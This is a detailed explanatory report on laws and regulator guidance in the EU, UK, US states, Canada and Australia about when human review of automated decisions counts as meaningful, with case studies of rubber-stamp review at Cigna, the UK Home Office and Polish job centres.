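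Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap left by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. An employer who really chooses between candidates, but uses a ranking to do so, would have to explain what part the ranking played.

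The oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because many of the technical standards did not exist yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and public services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

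The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Developers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which White & Case says lowers their risk if an individual employee lacks it. The Article 26 requirement for competent overseers remains, but until it applies, the AI Act requires less of a reviewer's employer than it did before the summer of 2026.

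### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) has the strictest rules discussed here on when a person must decide. It covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. If it had applied to Uber's deactivations, the company could not have defended an automated decision by offering a review afterwards.

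The directive also requires oversight of the system as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate, with the participation of workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. It needs enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so, because a reviewer with full authority on paper may not use it if each override annoys a manager. The GDPR and the AI Act contain no such protection for ordinary reviewers.

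Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

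Because these duties cover decisions that automated systems "took or supported", a platform cannot avoid them by showing that a person had the final say. It therefore gains much less from exaggerating that person's role. It could still name a clerk as the human who terminates accounts and have the clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision, so courts will probably turn to tests like the one in the Uber case.

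Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government is late, drivers cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind states. They would have to rely on Article 22 instead.

### The proposal to change Article 22

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed, but only in the same three situations as before. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban.

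In principle, a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to three cases, although judges might interpret exceptions to a ban more narrowly. The larger practical change was to the contract exception. At present, an online lender will have trouble showing that automation is necessary if its staff could assess the same applications. The Commission's wording would let the lender automate even if a person could make the decision.

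The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed the change and then partly restored it. Its February draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), deleted the amendment and left Article 22 as it was, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the national delegations, explains that the April version kept the prohibition, as several governments had demanded. But that version also included a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, saying that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it.

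A recital cannot override a law's articles, but judges use recitals to interpret the law, and this one would take away the most obvious argument against the lender. The May draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds a modest limit. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. The organisation would then be comparing automated methods with each other, and no longer with a decision made by a person. A further note in June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), reports no change to either passage.

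The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary of the position by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, covers the GDPR amendments but does not mention automated decisions. The May and June wording therefore seems the best available guide to what governments want from Article 22, though the summary may be incomplete.

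Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that Parliament had not adopted a position by late November. Talks between Parliament and the Council cannot begin until it does. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of the amendments that members of Parliament have proposed on data protection and online privacy. The existing Article 22 applies unchanged until Parliament and the Council agree.

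### The UK after 2025

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A sets the test for meaningful human involvement and defines a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B contains the restrictions, and Article 22C the safeguards. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and about further safeguards.

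| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Ban, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent | Permission, with safeguards |
| **Sensitive data** | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with substantial public interest |
| **Meaning of "solely"** | Left to guidelines and courts | In the statute: no meaningful human involvement |
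| **Minimum safeguards** | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

In the UK, an organisation also cannot take these decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose that the law approves in advance, so the organisation does not have to weigh it against people's rights.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the new articles in guidance dated 31 March 2026. The guidance was still labelled a draft in June 2026, so its details are likely to change, but the statutory definitions and safeguards are settled.

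The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of that guidance, defines a decision as a conclusion that is reached after some analysis of personal information and may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. This seems broad enough to include a credit score, which matters because the *SCHUFA* judgment does not bind UK courts. But the ICO excludes software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. That exclusion probably does not cover a rule like Michigan's, because comparing someone's reported income with wage records and inferring fraud is an analysis of personal information, even if the rule is crude. An agency could still try to rely on the exclusion.

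For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and to have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

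Even a careful review does not count if it happens after the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system does not count either, however much the designers shaped its results, because they finished long before any particular case arose. Nor does typing in the data. Under these rules, an organisation therefore cannot rely on Huq's observation that people take part in every automated decision as designers.

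Two of the guidance's examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's review counts as meaningful involvement. In the second, a bank's software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment histories, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The bank's decisions are solely automated, however well its staff handle challenges.

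The first example assumes that the manager does more than glance at the records. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how much a decision depends on profiling, because reviewers often struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile. For example, a count of late arrivals is much easier to check than a prediction that someone will be unproductive next month.

Spot checks are not enough, because the criteria apply each time an organisation makes a decision about a person. If reviewers carefully examine one case in ten, only that case has meaningful human involvement. Sampling is still worth doing, but it does not change the legal status of the other nine.

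### Involvement and intervention

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns against confusing "human involvement" with "human intervention". Human involvement is part of taking the decision, and it determines whether the special rules apply. Human intervention is a safeguard within those rules that lets a person affected by a solely automated significant decision ask for someone to review it. An organisation that offers intervention has in effect accepted that the first decision was automated, and the offer does not make that decision a human one.

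A person who intervenes after a decision must meet nearly the same standards as one who reviews a draft before it goes out. Both need training, authority and access to the original data. The later reviewer must also consider any new evidence from the person affected, which is an advantage because the earlier reviewer usually has only the organisation's account.

People need enough information about a decision to use the safeguard. The ICO expects organisations to explain the particular decision, including the factors behind it and any data from another organisation. A general privacy notice is not enough. An applicant refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risks the system identified. The organisation must respond to a challenge within a month, or within three months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

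Spot checks do not satisfy this safeguard either, because the person affected must be the one who requests the review. If reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the ICO regards this as a possible sign of a fault in the system. This sign is visible only if enough people challenge decisions, and in Michigan most of those accused never did.

### Real involvement or declared automation

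An organisation that wants to use software for significant decisions can therefore either give a person a real part in each one, or declare that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. If a member of staff approves the software's decisions only as a formality, the law still requires the safeguards.

The benefits agency's five reviewers share 2,000 draft notices a day, which leaves each reviewer just over a minute per case in a 7.5-hour working day. That is hardly enough time to open a claimant's file, so most of the notices would count as solely automated under the ICO's criteria. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the agency needs about 67 reviewers.

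If the agency instead declared the notices automated, and one claimant in 20 asked for a review, the reviews would take 25 hours of work a day at the same 15 minutes per case. Four reviewers could handle that, and they would see cases where the claimant had something to tell them. But deductions might start before the review ended unless the agency waited, and the plan would do little for claimants who did not open the letter. For a fraud finding, the agency would still have good reason to pay for a person to review the case beforehand, even if the law did not require it.

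The law might not allow declared automation. If the benefit depends on a disability, the notices may rest on health data, and a UK agency would then need a law that requires or authorises the automated decision, as well as a substantial public interest. In the EU, the agency would need an authorising law whatever data the notices used. Without any law it needs, the agency has to find the 67 reviewers, send fewer notices or do without the system.

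This difference also changes what an organisation gains from pretending that a person made the decision. In the EU, the pretence can make a forbidden decision look lawful. In the UK, where the decision is usually permitted anyway, it mainly lets the organisation avoid explaining decisions and handling challenges. That should make British organisations more willing to admit that their decisions are automated, though avoiding this work may still tempt those with many cases and few complaints.

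An organisation that is unsure whether its reviewers do enough can provide the safeguards required for automated decisions anyway. This follows the EDPS's proposal to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. In the UK, it removes most of the legal risk for ordinary data, because the organisation will already have done what Article 22C requires if its decisions turn out to be automated. In the EU, it removes only some of the risk, because such decisions still breach Article 22 if no exception applies, however good the safeguards are.

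## What do the rules outside Europe require?

In the EU and the UK, an organisation escapes the special rules on automated decisions if a person takes a real part in each one. California offers businesses a similar exemption, and Colorado does too but requires them to prove that they qualify. Other governments offer no such exemption. Several American states forbid health insurers to refuse care by software alone, Canada requires a person to make the final decision when the potential impact is high enough, and US federal agencies must offer people a review afterwards.

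### California's exemption for human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027 under the state's consumer privacy act. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that carries out a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it, which would have included a score that a reviewer used as a key factor. The agency later narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and its *FSOR Appendix B* restates that definition in reply to critics who still found it too broad.

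A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an automated system's output to make a decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must analyse it together with whatever else is relevant to the case, and must have the power to settle the decision, or alter it, in the light of what they find.

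A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions has no duties to people under these rules. Otherwise, it must tell people about the system before using it and, if they ask, explain how the system processed their data and what result it produced. It must also let them either opt out and use another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this last duty.

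Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and interviews those applicants. The recruiter is probably involved enough in those 20 decisions, but it is hard to see how they were involved in the other 380, having analysed only those applicants' rank.

However, the employer applies this test to itself, and the definition sets no minimum time per case. If the employer decides that its recruiter meets the test for all 400, it sends no notice. The 380 may then never learn that there was a ranking, which they would need to know to challenge the exemption.

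Many decisions fall outside the rules no matter what the reviewer does. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits.

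### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers California's five areas plus insurance and essential government services, and has no exemption for small businesses.

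Colorado's AI law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the statutory definition: the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring someone. A law firm's briefing, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), concludes that there is no categorical exception for human review, so a company can have a person check every output and still owe all the duties.

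Influence is hard to prove because it happens in the reviewer's head. In its August notice, the department proposed to presume influence whenever a decision-maker saw an output about someone and then made a decision consistent with it. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence, and the notice offered two standards for doing so. The stricter one required showing that the output's effect was trivial, while the looser one required showing only that other information had played a significantly larger role.

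The department chose the looser standard for its October draft, but business groups still objected. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption treated correlation as causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same correct answer as the software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw added that companies would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not exempt them from the law.

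The point about correlation is correct, since agreement alone doesn't show whether a reviewer was thinking. But that limit is also a reason to ask the company for evidence, because only the company knows what its reviewers did.

The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. It seems to have removed the condition that Crenshaw attacked, but in a way that widens the presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text, which presumes that a score or ranking matters if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption now applies even if the decision did not agree with the output, though a company can cite such a decision in its defence. It can also show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, and had the authority, the expertise and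 "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.

In one example from the rules, as Staney describes them, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The employer with 400 applicants would therefore owe notices to the 380 whom its recruiter never considered. Whether it owed notices to the other 20 would depend on what the recruiter had written down.

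Colorado's rule requires companies to show what their reviewers did, so companies know about this burden before they design the process. Uber faced a similar burden in Amsterdam and lost its case because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

However, the law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for a human reviewer. This leaves a gap, because a summary that omits the one fact in an applicant's favour can settle the case as firmly as a low score, and the reviewer may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

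### Colorado's right to a second look

When a covered system contributes to a refusal or another adverse outcome, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the statute, as summarised by ColoradoBiz, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant available evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. The company has 45 days to finish the review, and the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in it, according to Staney.

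The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that declines a human review because it is not "commercially reasonable" must support its refusal with specific evidence. Without that requirement, the exception could have made the right to review ineffective. Relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified reviewers are available.

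The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contained examples of how far a review would have to go. In one, software predicts that a tenant won't pay, and the landlord declines to renew the lease. The reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence that an investigation cleared them of some of the rental violations on file. Because the tenant is losing a home, the draft presumes that the review is commercially reasonable.

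In another example, a shop refuses someone a store credit card. The reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. This review would not help an applicant whose score was wrong, unless they had thought to use the separate right to correct it.

The same draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) records a dispute at the October hearing over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changed. Quality seems the better measure, because judging by changed outcomes would rate a reviewer who reverses decisions at random above one who carefully confirms correct ones.

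It is unclear when enforcement of Colorado's law will begin. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

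### Health insurers may not refuse care by software

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. After reports in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches, several US states passed laws on who must make these decisions.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025 and separate from the privacy rules, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues can do that, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer can still let software approve treatment. That fits the difference in severity, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money rather than possibly harming the patient's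 health.

Other states have chosen different words for much the same idea, and the words matter.

- Texas has since September 2025 prohibited the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Its insurance commissioner can audit how they use such systems.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from elsewhere.
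- Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, says that AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying care on these grounds.

Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis for the denial. Texas's word "partly" rules out that argument, but read literally it might also cover a denial that software recommended and a doctor then considered properly. Arizona regulates what the doctor does, which is closer to the actual concern but harder to check, because a regulator would need to know how long the file was open and which documents the doctor looked at. The power to audit may therefore protect Texan patients more than the strict wording does.

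State insurance laws also do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or produce assessments for officials to use, so it still applies when an official makes the final decision. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels.

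The levels depend on how serious the effects are and how easily the department could undo them. If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, its earnings-matching software could fall under any level, depending on what the agency did with a mismatch.

| Level | Effects | Use of the same software | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none, brief | Asks a claimant to confirm last month's earnings | The system |
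| **II** | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | Holds back $40 until the claimant confirms | The system |
| **III** | High, lasting, hard to reverse | Recovers thousands of dollars through a year of deductions | A person |
| **IV** | Very high, irreversible | Permanently ends a benefit that the claimant lives on | A person |

The questionnaire calculates the level from a score, so the agency would not choose a row from this table itself. Up to 25 per cent of the available risk points puts a system on Level I, up to 50 per cent on Level II, up to 75 per cent on Level III, and anything higher on Level IV. If the recovery notices scored 58 per cent, they would be on Level III, and a person would have to make every final decision.

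The questionnaire also awards points for precautions such as consultation, data checks and an appeals process. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The agency's score then falls from 58 to about 49, the notices drop to Level II, and the agency no longer needs a person to decide them.

This is partly reasonable, because a well-tested system with good appeals needs less case-by-case checking. But the deductions from a claimant's benefits are as large as before, and the agency answered the questions about itself. Publishing the answers is a partial safeguard, since outsiders can read and dispute them. It matters most for systems that score between 51 and 58 per cent, where the precautions determine whether claimants get a human decision.

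Canada's directive also does not specify how long the person must spend on a Level III decision. Five reviewers with 2,000 notices a day could therefore meet the requirement on paper, as they could elsewhere.

### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply a set of minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so here too having a reviewer does not exempt the agency from these practices.

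Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can use its existing appeals process for this.

An agency that wants to avoid these duties gains more by arguing that a system's output is not a "principal basis" for its decisions than by hiring a clerk to review them. A fraud score may or may not be a principal basis when officials weigh it together with four other documents, and the agency is the first to decide. Its chief AI officer can also waive individual practices in writing. The memorandum relies on appeals, which do little for people who never make one, like most of those accused in Michigan.

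### Australia: decisions by deemed officials

Australian social security law is unusual in that it lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each of those decisions as the department head's own. No one has to review the case, even nominally, for the decision to count as an official's.

Without a provision of this kind, an automated letter may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), the tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. The office later said that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and no official had done so. The man therefore could not hold the government to the letter. The dissenting judge thought the law had to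 keep up with how agencies now decide things.

Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised welfare debts from averaged income. In 2023, the royal commission on the scheme recommended that Australia adopt a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said agencies should tell people in plain language when a decision is automated and give them a clear way to seek review. The attorney-general's department began consulting on such a framework in late 2024.

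Parliament has enacted a narrower duty, which applies from 10 December 2026. Government agencies and larger businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make using personal information. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person then makes, so it still applies when a clerk signs off on the result. But it creates no right to human review, and a claimant who receives a debt notice is unlikely to check the privacy policy first.

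### What nominal review gains an organisation

The rules outside Europe use four main techniques, and some rules combine two. Each technique gives an organisation a different reason to employ a reviewer who only confirms the system's decision.

| Technique | Where | What a reviewer who only confirms can gain the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on automated denial** | Texas and California health insurance laws | A forbidden denial that looks lawful |
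| **Duty to review first** | Arizona's health insurance law; Canada's Levels III and IV | The appearance of compliance, with far fewer staff |
| **Right to review afterwards** | Colorado; the OMB memorandum; appeals under California's privacy rules | Cheap answers to the people who complain |
| **Exemption for human involvement** | California's privacy rules; in a weaker form, Colorado | Freedom from notices, explanations and appeals |

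Companies gain the most from nominal review when human review exempts them from the rules. An insurer that fakes a doctor's review must still send the patient a denial, which the patient can contest. A company that wrongly claims California's exemption for human review sends nothing that would reveal the automated system, so complaints are unlikely to expose it.

Lawmakers could remove this reward by ignoring human involvement when they decide which systems to cover, as the Canadian directive does. Crenshaw's worry about incentives then has some merit, because a company that reviews every case carefully has the same paperwork as one that doesn't. Canada can do this because it separately requires a human decision at the higher levels. A law that only grants notices and appeals lacks that requirement, so it may work better if it keeps some reward for real review.

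California and Colorado both have a test for whether human review is real. California defines what counts as review, while Colorado makes the company produce evidence of it. If a lender's reviewers approved draft loan refusals as fast as the benefits agency's reviewers approve notices, they could hardly analyse the other relevant information. The lender should therefore fail California's test, but an outsider would first have to find out how fast the reviewers work through their queue. In Colorado, the lender would have to show that its reviewers had the time reasonably necessary, and its own records of the queue would show that they did not.

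## How does human review become a formality?

A reviewer can have every power that California or Colorado requires and still do little more than confirm the software's output. Some reviewers never have time to open the file. Others read the promising cases and skim the rest, find that disagreeing takes far more work than agreeing, or worry about what a manager will think if they disagree. Laboratory experiments suggest that people also defer to software without these pressures, but the pressures are easier to document because evidence of them appears in manuals, staffing figures and budgets.

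### Unequal attention

In 2026 the ICO published what it had learned from employers about their automated recruitment tools. These tools commonly give candidates a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests. Employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. Most employers therefore believed that the software only supported their decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

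The managers mostly reviewed high-scoring applications. They weighed up those candidates' profiles and answers, but might only glance at a low-scoring candidate's application or not look at it at all. In a case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all the scores. The manager reads the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each of them.

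Having a manager read only the applications that software ranks highest is a sensible way to fill a vacancy. An employer with 400 applicants and ten posts will probably find ten good people among the top 40, and wrongly rejecting someone further down does it little harm. But the manager can catch only one kind of mistake. The manager may notice that the software has overrated a candidate when reading the application, but nobody reads the application of a candidate it has underrated, or hires them, so that mistake goes undiscovered. A manager who describes the process as careful may be remembering it accurately, because most of the time went into reading the top applications carefully.

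The ICO's findings do not show how common this is among British employers. The ICO "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers, and employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this, but it gives no count of unopened applications. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. A survey that asks people whether they automate will miss employers who wrongly believe a manager is deciding.

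Employers can reasonably object that they buy these tools to save labour, and the ICO accepts that the tools necessarily reduce human involvement. But employers can still declare the rejections automated and provide the safeguards.

### Too little time

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied claims without opening the patient's file, according to ProPublica, which investigated the company's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system with The Capitol Forum in 2023. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors working as medical directors signed the denials in batches. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said the work consisted of clicking and submitting, and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

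One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in the patient, himself a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Nobody can judge a claim sensibly in 1.2 seconds, but more time does not guarantee a sensible decision, since the second doctor had at least considered the records and still upheld the denial.

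Cigna had a financial reason to want quick denials. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse to screen the claim and a medical director to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. The cost of real review had therefore protected patients with small claims, and PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna went on to add the test, which would probably have saved less than it cost to review each claim properly.

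Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. When two members sued in California, the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist, and said it used the technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures.

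Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. He argued that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each by hand would add expense without benefit. If the list is accurate, this might justify using it, but it does not justify the doctors' signatures on the denials. Muney's statement also contradicts the company's account of what its doctors did.

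The documents are good evidence of speed and volume, but they do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would not show this either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal.

Most time pressure is less extreme. A later ProPublica report, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do these cases well in that time. Four minutes is harder for an outsider to judge than 1.2 seconds, because it is enough for a simple request but far too short for a long file, and an average review time would not distinguish between the two.

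### When disagreeing takes more work

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case an official should consider next and for what action. According to training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International obtained, an official who rejects a recommendation about returning someone to their home country must tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation (Asian Lite, 2024). To accept the recommendation, the official clicks a button and confirms that the case is up to date on other systems. Privacy International argues that this difference pushes officials towards accepting.

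If the explanation takes two minutes, an official who doubts ten recommendations in a day can save 20 minutes by accepting them all despite those doubts. The form also records reasoning only for rejections, so a supervisor can read and criticise the reasoning behind a wrong rejection but not behind a wrong acceptance. The Home Office declined to comment when asked whether the design favoured acceptance.

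The manuals required officials to explain rejections but not acceptances. Explaining rejections could help the department correct a bad rule, and a manager may want to know why someone has dropped a case. The same arguments apply to acceptances, at least for a sample of them.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over a freedom of information request, gives the Home Office's side. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Nothing happens to a migrant when an official clicks "accept", because staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system. The department also said that IPIC recommends only which cases to take up first, not whether to grant an application or bail.

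The Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, accepted this account, but he was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of its documents and did not need to examine how officials behave in practice. Privacy International reads the training materials as covering recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme. Computer Weekly reported that the group complained about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, arguing in a 94-page legal submission that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

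The manuals show which answer is easier to give, but not whether officials give it more often as a result. Testing that would take figures on how often officials reject recommendations, preferably from before and after a change to the form. The harm also depends on who is right about IPIC's scope. If it only puts cases in order, a careless click matters less, though it can still matter to the person whose removal moves to the top of the list.

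### Authority that staff rarely used

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were assigned the third profile, for people with the least "employment potential", which offered hardly any help. They could not appeal. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile from 24 items, and the counsellor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases.

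Of the counsellors, 49.3 per cent had changed a profile at least once, so many of them evidently knew how. But making a change was unattractive, because the counsellor had to type a justification and the software warned that the system registered every change, which the ministry could then check.

The ministry's training materials also allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy" between the person's attitude and their answers. The materials presented unemployed people as likely to cheat, and the ministry advised counsellors not to show them the list of possible answers. A counsellor who followed this advice would have been looking for dishonest claimants rather than mistakes by the software.

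There is less evidence about what local managers told their staff. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This does not show that any manager threatened them. In many offices the computer's result was final, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment.

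Counsellors had little time for each case. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and that their reluctance depended on policy and on how the office worked. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technical factors, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. If this is right, warning counsellors about automation bias would have done little to help them, since many already doubted the software.

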